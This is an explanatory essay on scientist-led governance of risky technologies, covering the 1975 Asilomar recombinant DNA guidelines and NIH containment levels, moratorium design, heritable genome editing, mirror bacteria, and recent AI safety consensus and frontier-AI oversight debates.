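# Researcher-led guidelines for keeping AI and other transformative technologies safe and beneficial

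## What researcher-led guidelines are and how they take effect

Researcher-led guidelines are rules or proposals for handling a technology, written mainly by scientists and scholars, regardless of who later adopts them. Scientists have written such guidelines for half a century, often before any government had passed laws on the technology. Biologists met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to agree on safe ways of working with recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different organisms), and a 2017 conference there produced a list of principles for AI. Later proposals range from publication rules to international limits on what anyone may build.

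In a recent example, Singapore convened AI safety researchers in May 2026. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the outcome as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Most of it is a research agenda, but a companion report sets out ten principles for AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as produce text. One is "least privilege", which means giving an agent no more access than its task requires. Officials from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and staff of AI companies worked on the text alongside the professors, so the word "mainly" in the definition matters here.

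### Transformative technology, soft law and dual-use research

A transformative technology is one that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did, for good or ill. AI is the leading candidate. The comparison with the industrial revolution goes back at least to Holden Karnofsky's 2016 definition of "transformative AI". In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) compared that definition with three others and found them ambiguous. They proposed defining transformative change as practically irreversible, meaning that no group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it. They then distinguished three levels of such change. Nuclear weapons are an example of the first level, since they permanently changed warfare but left most of economic life alone. Electricity is an example of the second, since it changed nearly everything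 people do. The industrial revolution is an example of the third, since it also changed the long-run trends in income and well-being.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone saw no consensus that any single technology, even steam power, had ever reached that highest level alone. They thought AI might be unusual because it is a method that produces a cluster of technologies, from language software to robots. Irreversibility also explains much of the urgency in this field, because rules about a change that nobody can undo have to be in place beforehand.

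Most researcher-led guidelines begin as soft law, meaning rules that state expectations without legal penalties for breaking them. Soft law also includes rules that researchers did not lead, such as the AI principles that the OECD, an organisation of 38 countries, published in 2019. *Soft law 2.0*, a study by a team at Arizona State University, counted 634 soft-law programmes on AI up to the end of 2019. Governments had started about a third of them, and only 20 dated from before 2015. The collection included 158 lists of principles and just 12 voluntary moratoria or bans, which suggests that principles are easier to write.

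Dual-use research is research whose results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, an experiment that alters which species a virus can infect may help health agencies recognise a dangerous strain early, but it may also help someone make one. This broad category would include a good part of biology, and regulators have usually tried to govern a narrower class. ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* records that under the 2012 US policy, "dual use research of concern" covered life-science work whose results people could foreseeably and directly misapply to pose a significant threat.

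### Why researchers act first, and why their agreement may not bind

Researchers usually know before anyone else what their next experiment could do. Legislatures move more slowly, and they want evidence. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI described the resulting problem in its *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026. Governments need solid science to regulate AI well, but the chance to use that science may have passed by the time it is solid. The legal scholar Gary Marchant called the interval before regulation arrives a "governance gap". In *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, he expected soft law to fill most of that gap, with traditional regulation coming only piecemeal.

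Researchers also have credibility with one another. A virologist who would ignore a ministry's circular may listen to a colleague who has run the same experiment and decided to stop.

Researchers don't always spot a hazard early. *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (World Health Organization, 2026) warned that many life scientists may not recognise when their own work has dual-use potential. In AI, the people best placed to spot hazards also tend to work for the companies building the technology. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) noted that most details about the technology and its risks have come from the companies themselves. Outside scientists who want to draft sensible rules often need the companies' permission to get the information.

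Even a well-informed agreement among scientists binds only those who choose to keep it. A rival laboratory that stayed away from the meeting can publish first. Funders can pay someone else to do the work, a company may want to turn it into a product, and a state may want it for its armed forces. Those who hold back put themselves at a disadvantage, and if others carry on, their restraint may change little except who gets there first. Weak incentives are often a bigger problem than ignorance of the right precautions. Bengio and colleagues judged that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers.

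### Five stages of progress

It helps, then, to separate what scientists have written down from what anyone does about it. A guideline's progress falls into five stages.

| Stage | What has happened | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Someone has published the rule | The text itself |
| Agreed | A group of experts has endorsed it | Signatures, a vote, a joint statement |
| Adopted | Those whom the rule addresses have made it their own policy | A laboratory manual, a company policy, a treaty signature |
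| Followed | They act on it, including when that is costly | Records of conduct, inspections, audits |
| Enforced | Someone imposes a cost on those who break it | Withdrawn grants, fines, lost contracts |

An invented example shows how proposed, agreed and adopted rules differ. Suppose three microbiologists worry about soil bacteria that laboratories are engineering to digest plastic. They publish a letter proposing that nobody take such a strain out of a sealed cabinet until a second laboratory has checked that it dies in ordinary soil. At the next congress of their society, the members vote for the rule by a wide margin, which makes it an agreed rule, although few of the voters run the buildings where the work happens. Thirty universities then adopt the rule by writing it into their laboratory manuals. A start-up with private money and the most advanced strain does not adopt it, despite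 the large majority at the congress.

A year later, somebody compares the manuals with the cabinet logs. Twenty universities waited for the second check every time. Ten did not, mostly because the few laboratories able to run the check had a four-month queue. Those ten had adopted the rule without following it, which nobody could have learned from their manuals. The national research council then announces that it will withdraw grants from any laboratory that skips the check, and it withdraws one grant. The ten universities start following the rule, but the start-up has no grant to lose and continues as before.

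So a guideline's progress can only be stated for a particular group. The stages usually come in this order, but they don't have to. A parliament can enforce a rule on people who never agreed to it, and laboratories sometimes follow a sensible habit for years before anyone writes it down. A rule can also pass all five stages without making anyone safer, for example if the soil test in the example above is a poor one, however well it is enforced.

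### The levers

Research money influenced the ten universities, and it is probably the strongest way to influence academic science. In July 2026, for example, the United States Government (2026) issued its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which replaced the earlier dual-use rules. Federal agencies may no longer fund "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven listed ways and could have serious consequences for society. Researchers must attest in writing whether a proposal meets the definition, and an independent body reviews borderline cases. Those who break the rules can lose their current grants and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years. Institutions that take federal life-science money must also report such work when somebody else pays for it.

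The United States Government strongly encourages, but does not require, institutions without federal funding to set up equivalent oversight. It acknowledged in a footnote that stopping the research at every US organisation would need further legislation. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their implementing guidance, so as of December 2026 it is too early to say how well laboratories comply.

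Journals could serve as a checkpoint because scientists need to publish, but an author rejected by one journal can try another. The same US policy only invites editors to consider stricter review for manuscripts on potentially dangerous work. WHO found that many editors and publishers voluntarily assess submissions for dual-use risk, but that practice is inconsistent across journals and no international standard exists for weighing the risks against the benefits.

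Professional norms work through training, codes of conduct and the opinion of colleagues. The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, for example, give scientists ten elements for a code of conduct, including research ethics, education and care in sharing findings. The document draws on earlier ethical guidelines for chemists. Such codes cost little and can reach people who have no funder, but they have the least influence on people who don't care what other scientists think.

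Buyers such as hospitals and ministries can also enforce a guideline by writing it into their contracts and refusing suppliers who won't accept it. The US policy takes a mild version of this approach, warning institutions that don't receive federal funding that neglecting oversight may affect their eligibility for government contracts. Insurers could apply similar pressure. *Soft law 2.0*, by a team at Arizona State, lists insurance coverage, grants and publication in leading journals among the benefits that others can make conditional on compliance.

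Company policy matters most where private firms do the work, as they do in AI. Management can adopt a guideline in a week, order staff to follow it and pay for the training, but it can drop the guideline just as quickly. The Arizona State team feared that programmes without incentives and means of implementation would never take effect, or would serve as what critics call ethics-washing. It listed outside verification among the remedies.

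Law can bind people who won't follow guidelines voluntarily, and the prospect of a law can change behavior before one is passed. Video-game publishers, for example, set up their own age-rating system to keep the government from imposing one. Legislators also draw on existing guidelines. *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance*, from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, traces the requirements for transparency, accountability and the protection of fundamental rights in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 to ethics guidelines that an EU expert group drew up in 2019. Those five years were fast for legislation but slow given how quickly AI changes.

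### Frontier AI in December 2026

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build them. These models write and rewrite large computer programs and produce new results in science. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported that its newest model had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and had taken 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Anthropic offers everyone a version with strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, and offers the other version, Mythos, to approved organisations. Companies also have more powerful models that they have not released, as Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained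 parameters of open-weight models, which Bengio and colleagues put 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability. A precaution that only the leading companies take may therefore delay the general availability of an ability by less than a year.

AI now does part of the research that produces the next AI. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff over about 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026. It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the speed-up. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and progress on messier work may have sped up less. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions, unaided, to the most important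 parts of training a model. If it could, the result might be recursive self-improvement, a repeating cycle in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Two weeks later Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also at METR, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure, which is a problem for any rule that takes effect at a measured level of ability. According to Chan and Huamani, the US administration currently encourages AI companies to police themselves on safety.

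### The kinds of instrument

Researchers' proposals for AI and other powerful technologies mostly take one of these forms:

- Safety levels match containment, meaning physical, biological or digital barriers around the thing under study, to the estimated hazard of the work.
- A moratorium is an agreed halt to a defined activity until a date or condition arrives.
- Publication and access rules settle who may see a result, use a method or download a model.
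- Lists of principles set out values that developers and users ought to respect, usually in general terms.
- A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI model that is meant to trigger stated safeguards, and developers publish their thresholds in policies known as safety frameworks.
- In an external audit, a body that the developer does not control examines the developer's systems or conduct.
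- Shared scientific assessments gather what a field knows about a risk, and some also rank what it should study next.
- Red lines are uses or behaviours of AI to prohibit whatever their benefits, and some proposals would give an international body the job of policing them.

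## The 1975 safety rules for recombinant DNA

Scientists who argue that their field can govern itself often point to recombinant DNA. In July 1974, eleven biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments. Less than two years later, researchers in the United States had to follow rules that grew out of this request to receive federal funding. The rules set safety levels for experiments that turned out to pose very little danger. The episode is good evidence about how scientists can agree on rules and get others to follow them, but much weaker evidence about whether such rules prevent disasters.

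### The technique and the feared accident

A gene is a stretch of DNA that codes for one protein. In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA with enzymes that leave matching ends, so that fragments from unrelated species will join. The National Institutes of Health's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) describes how researchers join a foreign fragment to a vector, a small piece of DNA that can carry it into a living cell. A common vector is the plasmid, a ring of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their chromosome. The host cell copies the foreign DNA every time it divides. By 1976 researchers had used this method to put genes from toads and fruit flies into the bacterium *E. coli*.

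*E. coli* was convenient because geneticists knew it so well, but strains of it live in the human gut, where they can exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. Many biochemists then drew cultures into pipettes by mouth, and people feared that one might swallow some *E. coli* carrying DNA from a tumour virus. The bacteria could pass that DNA to others in the gut, which would then spread from person to person and cause an epidemic of cancer. Other feared accidents involved the gene for botulinum toxin or genes for antibiotic resistance. Nobody knew of a case in which the technique had produced a dangerous organism.

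In 1972 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and his group joined bacterial DNA to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in small laboratory animals. They planned to put the product into *E. coli*. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, heard of the plan and telephoned Berg to object. Berg was annoyed, but he shelved the experiment after talking it over with colleagues. This account comes from *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study that draws on interviews with Berg, the biologist David Baltimore and the Harvard geneticist George Church.

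### From the letter to the guidelines

Making Berg's first recombinants had taken unusual skill. A much easier method became known in 1973, and Berg told Grace that it made the technique simple enough for a high-school class. Scientists at a conference that June voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to investigate the hazards, and the Academy formed a committee chaired by Berg. Meanwhile, other laboratories were requesting plasmids. Some planned the experiment that Berg had given up, and Time's *Doomsday* quotes him as saying he was "really shocked".

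In July 1974 the committee published its letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists worldwide not to give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new abilities to make toxins, and not to link DNA from animal viruses to anything that could copy itself in bacteria. This halt was to last until someone had evaluated the hazards or found ways to keep the molecules from spreading. For other animal DNA, they asked only that scientists think hard before splicing it into bacteria. They also asked NIH, the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research would suffer.

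About 150 people came to the meeting at Asilomar in February 1975, among them 52 foreign scientists, 16 journalists and 4 lawyers. The organisers had planned to issue the final statement as their own, without a vote, because they thought they would lose one. On the last evening the lawyers explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if a recombinant organism hurt somebody, and Berg recalled that some of the audience turned pale. The next day the organisers gave in to a request for a vote. By one observer's account, no more than five or six people voted against any part of the statement. James Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed the 1974 letter, were among the opponents.

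The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that containment match the estimated risk as closely as possible. It described four levels of risk, from minimal to high, and the precautions for each. The precautions were to start strict and loosen as knowledge improved. It also advised researchers to put off a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

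NIH's new advisory committee spent the rest of 1975 turning the Asilomar recommendations into detailed rules. It circulated a draft that summer, and most of the critics who wrote in thought it too lax. Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH, heard further objections at a public meeting and released the final guidelines on 23 June 1976. The National Institutes of Health (1976) noted in its announcement that the Asilomar recommendations would have allowed research under less strict conditions than the guidelines did.

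### How the levels worked

The guidelines used two scales at once. One, physical containment, ran from P1 to P4. Singer (1977) explains in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* that P1 meant the ordinary good habits of a microbiology laboratory. P2 and P3 added equipment such as safety cabinets, as well as rooms kept at lower air pressure than the rest of the building so that air would leak in rather than out. P4 meant an isolated facility like those researchers used for the most dangerous known microbes.

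Biological containment relied on the organism itself and had three levels, EK1 to EK3. Most researchers used K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that does not normally settle in the human bowel. K-12 with standard vectors counted as EK1. EK2 required a genetically weakened bacterium or vector, such as a bacterium that depended on a nutrient it would not find outside the laboratory, and laboratory tests showing that the foreign DNA hardly ever survived elsewhere. EK3 required further tests in animals, including humans or other primates. Every permitted experiment needed a level on both scales, in case one barrier failed.

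The required levels depended mostly on where the foreign DNA came from. These are some of the requirements for "shotgun" experiments, in which the researcher chops up all of an organism's DNA and inserts the unsorted fragments into *E. coli*:

| Source of the DNA | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Primates | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| Other mammals | P3 with EK2 |
| Birds | P3 with EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 with EK2 |
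| Cold-blooded vertebrates, embryonic tissue | P2 with EK1 |
| Plants | P2 with EK1 |

Primates got the strictest rating because their genes are the most likely to work in a human body and their tissue may carry viruses that infect people. Embryonic tissue got a lower rating because it is less likely to carry viruses. Any cold-blooded vertebrate or plant known to make a dangerous toxin moved up to P3 with EK2.

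Suppose that in January 1977 a biologist wants to study the chicken gene for a protein in egg white. The biologist first checks the list of forbidden experiments, which covers dangerous pathogens, potent toxins, the release of recombinant organisms into the environment and a few other things, and finds that this experiment is not on it. Nobody has isolated the gene yet, so the biologist will have to insert all of the chicken's DNA in fragments and then look for the right one. This counts as a shotgun experiment with bird DNA, which requires a P3 laboratory and an EK2 host. NIH has so far certified only one crippled strain of bacterium, for use with either of two plasmids, and one crippled virus as an alternative vector.

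Once the biologist has found the colony of bacteria that carries the egg-white gene, and has shown rigorously that it carries nothing harmful, the work may continue at P2 with EK1. If the researcher purifies the gene beforehand, so that the fragment makes up at least 99% of the DNA by weight and contains no harmful genes, the experiment may drop one step on either scale, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. A colleague who wants to run the shotgun experiment with monkey DNA must find room in one of the few P4 facilities, because nobody has yet submitted an EK3 host for certification.

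The ranking rested on very little data, despite its apparent precision. The committee that wrote it admitted that the hazards could for now only be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted upon". This made the provision for annual review very important.

*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for the US Congress, describes how NIH loosened the rules. By 1978 NIH had concluded that the original version was unnecessarily restrictive, and its revision that December set up a regular procedure for changes, with public notice and open meetings. In January 1980 NIH lowered the physical containment requirements for some of the work with K-12, the bacterial host in about 80% of all studies. In July 1981 it exempted K-12 experiments from the guidelines. By then, Baltimore and a colleague had proposed making the remaining rules a voluntary code without penalties. A working group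 disagreed, and in February 1982 the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

### What made the rules bind

Although the guidelines were not law, universities had to follow them or lose their grants from NIH, which paid for most of the research in the field. Other federal agencies that funded such work, including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense, soon adopted the same conditions.

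Enforcement began inside each institution. Researchers had to estimate the hazard and propose a containment level in their grant applications, and NIH's scientific reviewers checked whether the level was right. A biohazards committee at the university inspected the laboratory and certified it to NIH every year. As the rules loosened, these local committees took on more of the work. From 1980, many researchers using K-12 had to notify only their own committee, without sending NIH the details.

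Companies were free to ignore these rules. Baltimore told Grace that everyone in industry obeyed every recommendation of the NIH committee, but Johnson's more cautious 1982 statement that most industries had decided to comply is probably safer to rely on. Grace attributes their compliance partly to social pressure and partly to the firms' own incentives, and adds that they had more money to spend on safety than universities did. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspects that the small size of the field also made a voluntary consensus easier to reach than it would be today.

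In 1977 and 1978 members of Congress introduced several bills, ranging from licences for laboratories to a total moratorium until someone had assessed the risk. Four committees held hearings. Two of the bills got through committee, but neither reached the floor of the House or the Senate. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers of Asilomar, had written in 1976 that "we are all trying to stop any interest in legislation" because a law would be inflexible. NIH later loosened its rules much faster than Congress usually amends a statute, which supports her argument to some extent. Her statement also shows that the scientists were keeping their rules partly to avoid stricter ones.

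### The dispute in Cambridge

Local government was harder to keep out. Harvard wanted to build a special laboratory for recombinant DNA work in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the city council held a hearing on 23 June 1976, the day Fredrickson released the guidelines. The hearing opened with high-school students singing "This Land Is Your Land", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. In the recording in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who wanted to ban the research from the city, tells the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet" because lay people would not know the abbreviations.

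On 7 July the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month halt to experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment. *Current Opinion*, published by Science for the People, an activist group that opposed the scientists' handling of the matter and sued NIH over it, calls this a "good faith" moratorium. The council later extended it by three more months. It also appointed a review board of residents. Cambridge Day lists among them a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company and a physician, none of whom had done biological research. The board met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, as a jury would.

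In December the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under rules adapted from NIH's. The Cambridge City Council put these rules into an ordinance in February 1977, adding requirements that included a safety manual for each institution, mandatory training and a city biohazards committee. Mayor Vellucci's amendment for a complete ban failed, as Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, and he then voted for the ordinance with everyone else. As a local law, the ordinance applied regardless of who funded the research, so in Cambridge it covered the privately funded work that Congress had left unregulated.

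### Testing the success story

Grace wrote the case study to test the usual account of Asilomar as a triumph of foresight. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, published it alongside the interviews but cautioned that nobody had independently checked the conclusions.

The accidents that people feared in 1975 have not happened. Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented hazard to public health. It is less clear whether the organisers should have expected this. Some of Berg's colleagues think so, because microbes take up foreign DNA in nature all the time. Berg answered that the organisers had overestimated the risk but were right to be prudent, since they had no data.

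Some of the arguments for safety were available at the time. The Harvard bacteriologist Bernard Davis wrote to Berg in September 1974 that recombinants arise constantly in nature, and that any with an advantage would already be widespread. NIH made a similar point with a calculation. If a new strain makes up 90% of a bacterial population but grows 10% more slowly than its natural rival, it falls to one part in a million after 207 generations, or about eight days at one generation an hour. The calculation assumes that the foreign gene is a burden to the bacterium. But a gene for antibiotic resistance, which the 1974 Berg letter had singled out, may be a great help wherever people are taking the antibiotic. It seems that the risk looked small but nobody in 1975 could rule it out.

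The halt seems to have held. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* and Berg both called it "universally observed", although many scientists had protested. Nobody inspected laboratories to check, so the evidence is largely the word of people close to events. The signers' request was also fairly easy to meet. They named only two types of experiment, keeping the list short partly so that others would accept it, and the conference replaced the halt with graded rules after seven months.

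Accounts differ on how much the rules hampered research. Watson complained of losing a couple of years thinking about regulations instead of science. Herbert Boyer, another signer of the 1974 letter, called the conference "a nightmare", and Cohen thought that people with contrary opinions had been afraid to voice them. But human insulin made by bacteria was in clinical trials by 1980, so the rules can hardly have crippled the field. They also had a benefit that did not depend on whether the feared risk was real. The new methods had attracted biochemists who poured gallons of live culture down the drain, to the horror of people trained to handle pathogens, and the guidelines forced these biochemists to learn better habits.

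It is much less clear that the precautions would have been enough against a real danger. Church and colleagues later retested the crippled bacteria and found that they could survive by feeding on the contents of burst wild *E. coli*. Physical barriers also have limits. Grace imagines that organisms escape once a month and that better procedures halve the rate. This would halve the harm from an organism that causes a brief stomach ache, but if a single escape would devastate civilisation, it would only delay the disaster by about a month.

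The scientists might not have stopped for longer even if the evidence had looked worse. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that people tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were risky. Pollack, who had first raised the alarm, admitted to Grace's sources that the same worry about Pollack's own work would probably have been easy to explain away.

### What the scientists left out

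Baltimore opened the Asilomar conference by ruling out discussion of the genetic engineering of human beings and the use of the technique in weapons. The historian Sheldon Krimsky, whose book on the controversy Grace quotes at length, objected that this left only the hazards of experiments that the participants wanted to do. The discussion left out commercial uses and deliberate misuse. Few experts in public health and the environment took part, although they had relevant knowledge and less to gain from the research. The organisers edited the statement after the vote and would not publish one working group's dissent at length beside it. Krimsky suspects that they wanted to avoid appearing divided because that might have invited others to take over.

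Critics have since extended this into an argument about democracy. An essay for the fiftieth anniversary in 2025, which the Center for Genetics and Society excerpted, treats self-regulation as the real legacy of Asilomar. Scientists hold the meeting up as a model, and the organisers of the 2017 AI conference chose the same site. The essay argues that self-regulation may win the public's acquiescence for a while but breeds distrust in the long run. Boyer was blunter and found the attempt to head off government regulation self-serving.

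The organisers replied that they had narrowed the agenda on purpose. Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that there had been too little time, and that applications such as human genetic engineering were too speculative to discuss when risky experiments were about to start. Baltimore felt that scientists were not qualified to answer the ethical questions for everyone else. He and Berg believed that the meeting succeeded because it kept to scientific questions, and they doubted that the format would suit disputes about values, such as the one over stem cells. Berg also thought that having reporters in the room kept Asilomar from looking like a secret meeting whose conclusions everyone else had to live with.

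This is a good defence of the agenda for the three-day meeting in February 1975, but a less convincing reason for scientists to keep control afterwards. The Cambridge review is evidence against their keeping it. A board of lay people there spent four months on the question and reached a position close to NIH's own rules, so the fear that public involvement would end in panic looks exaggerated.

The rules also did not cover weapons, which was a more serious omission. One of the working groups at Asilomar called for an international treaty against military uses, and after the meeting Baltimore wrote to the US arms-control agency to ask whether the existing convention on biological weapons covered them. In June 1982 the NIH committee considered adding a ban to the guidelines but decided that the convention, which the Soviet Union had also adopted, was broad enough. After the Soviet Union fell,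 it emerged that its scientists had been using recombinant DNA to engineer weapons, the worst known misuse of the technology. A ban in an American funding agency's rules would not have stopped them.

### Public laboratories then, private companies now

Berg thought timing had a lot to do with the outcome. A few companies sent people to Asilomar, including Eli Lilly, which sold most of the insulin in the United States and hoped to make it in bacteria. But nearly everyone who could do the experiments worked at a university or a public institute. Money changed the politics within a few years. Berg believed the prospect of commercial products eventually made people lose interest in banning the research, and he told Grace that publicly funded scientists with concerns should join with the public before commercial interests become involved.

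That moment has passed for frontier AI. A few competing companies do most of the work and hold most of the evidence about its risks. Some of the pressures that worked in the 1970s, such as the fear of lawsuits or stricter legislation, could still work on them. But the most important one is missing, because AI companies pay for their own experiments. NIH paid for the recombinant DNA experiments, so it could turn a committee's recommendations into binding conditions of funding.

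## Calls to pause or prohibit research

In 1974, biologists postponed experiments simply because colleagues asked them to. Scientists have since called for halts to the creation of gene-edited babies and mirror-image bacteria and, from 2023, to the training of the most powerful AI. Only some of these halts took effect. Much of the difference comes from how the calls were drafted and how much people would have to give up.

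### The parts of a moratorium

Anyone who drafts a moratorium has to decide what activity stops, who has to stop, how others would notice a breach, and what ends the halt.

A narrow pause or ban requires people to give up less, so more of them will accept it, but the risky work may continue under another description, while a broad one covers more of the dangerous work and a lot of harmless work too. Everyone able to do the research has to stop. If only five laboratories in the world have the equipment, a telephone call may be enough to arrange this, but a technique that works in any fertility clinic needs the agreement of thousands of strangers.

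How easily observers can detect a breach of a pause or ban depends on the evidence it leaves. A laboratory can test the DNA of a child born from an edited embryo. Training a large AI model takes a data center full of chips, which is hard to hide, but an outside observer cannot easily tell whether the chips are training a model or running one for customers.

A moratorium can end on a set date or when a condition is met. Anyone can check a date, but the danger may be unchanged when it arrives. A condition can be tied more closely to the danger, but someone has to judge whether it has been met, and if nobody can meet it, the moratorium becomes a ban.

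These choices affect each other, as an illustration with invented numbers shows. Suppose a laboratory that secretly breaks a pause gains 10, in whatever it values, and keeps the gain, but loses 30 if someone catches it. If the chance of detection is *p*, breaking the pause is worth 10 − 30*p* on average. That is a loss only when *p* is above one third, so the pause holds only if detection is likelier than one in three. With the loss fixed at 30, the required chance rises with the gain:

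| Gain from breaking the pause | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | above 10% |
| 10 | above 33% |
| 20 | above 67% |
| 27 | above 90% |
| 40 | no chance is high enough |

In the last row even certain detection leaves the laboratory 10 ahead, and only a heavier penalty would help.

Competition makes a pause harder to enforce. Suppose the same laboratory, with its gain of 10, would also lose 8 if a competitor secretly continued its research during the pause, and could avoid this loss by continuing too. If the laboratory thinks there is an even chance that the competitor is cheating, breaking the pause is worth 14 before any penalty, and the required chance of detection rises to 47%. If it feels sure, the required chance rises to 60%. A pause can therefore collapse because laboratories suspect each other, even if none has yet broken it.

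The arithmetic leaves out people who would refuse to do the work whatever the reward. Their gain from it is below zero, so they don't need monitoring. The arithmetic also holds only if someone imposes the loss of 30, and enforcement has often been weak.

### Heritable human genome editing

CRISPR, a method for cutting DNA at a chosen place, made it cheap to alter genes in living cells from 2012 onwards. Doctors can use it to treat a patient's blood cells, and the patient's children do not inherit the change. But an edit to an embryo reaches nearly every cell of the future child, including the eggs or sperm, so later generations can inherit the edit and any mistakes.

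Two groups of scientists called for restraint in March 2015. Edward Lanphier and colleagues, writing in *Nature*, wanted researchers to stop modifying human reproductive cells. A week later, a group in *Science* that included Paul Berg, David Baltimore and Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of CRISPR editing, asked only that scientists strongly discourage attempts to produce a child with an edited genome. In December, an international summit in Washington, convened by the American, British and Chinese science academies, adopted the narrower position. It concluded that laboratory research could continue, but that clinical use would be irresponsible until researchers had settled the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society that a particular use was appropriate.

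In November 2018 it emerged that He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, had edited embryos to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells, and that twin girls had been born. A third child was born later. He told a second summit, held in Hong Kong, that he felt proud. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans, and some had advised against them, but none raised a public alarm in time. The 2015 consensus had a clear scope but named no body to report to and no penalty, so detection depended on colleagues choosing to speak up. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally, and China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos.

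In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis and again Berg, made a more definite proposal in *Nature*. They wanted governments to allow no clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, each country could choose to allow it after giving public notice, consulting others for about two years, assessing the case openly and securing broad support among its people. Doudna did not sign. Governments did not adopt the framework as drafted. But in the first test after He's experiment, when the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced plans in 2019 to edit embryos, the Russian health ministry called clinical use premature.

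By then, national laws restricted the use of edited embryos more than scientists' promises did. A 2020 survey by Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with possible exceptions, and that none expressly permitted it. In the United States, Congress has used an annual budget clause since the end of 2015 to keep the Food and Drug Administration from considering clinical trials of the procedure.

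In May 2025 three organisations for gene and cell therapy, including the main industry group, called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing, which would extend the halt to 2035. Their members sell or develop treatments that patients do not pass on to their children, so they have little to gain from edited babies and could lose a lot from a scandal. At the end of 2025 the halt had wide legal backing and one known breach, but pressure to end it had grown, and for the first time there were investors who stood to gain if it ended. At least two American start-ups had announced research into heritable editing by then, one of them with about $30 million. Both said that they would establish safety first.

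### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make some of the reversed molecules, which are promising as drugs because the body's enzymes are slow to break them down. A mirror bacterium would be an entire living cell built from reversed molecules.

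In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 colleagues warned in *Science* against making mirror bacteria. Immune defences in people, animals and plants recognise microbes largely by molecular shape, and many might fail to detect a mirror cell. The viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it. If it could live on nutrients that have no handedness, it might spread through soil and sea and cause fatal infections in many species at once. A technical report of about 300 pages accompanied the article. The group thought that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and that adding safety features to the organism would not be enough. It recommended that research aimed at making mirror bacteria not be permitted, and that funders announce they would not pay for it, unless compelling evidence of safety emerged.

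Several signatories had been working toward building a mirror cell. Adamala's laboratory in Minnesota had received public money to explore the idea, but abandoned the goal after looking into the risks. This made the warning hard to dismiss as scientists complaining about someone else's field.

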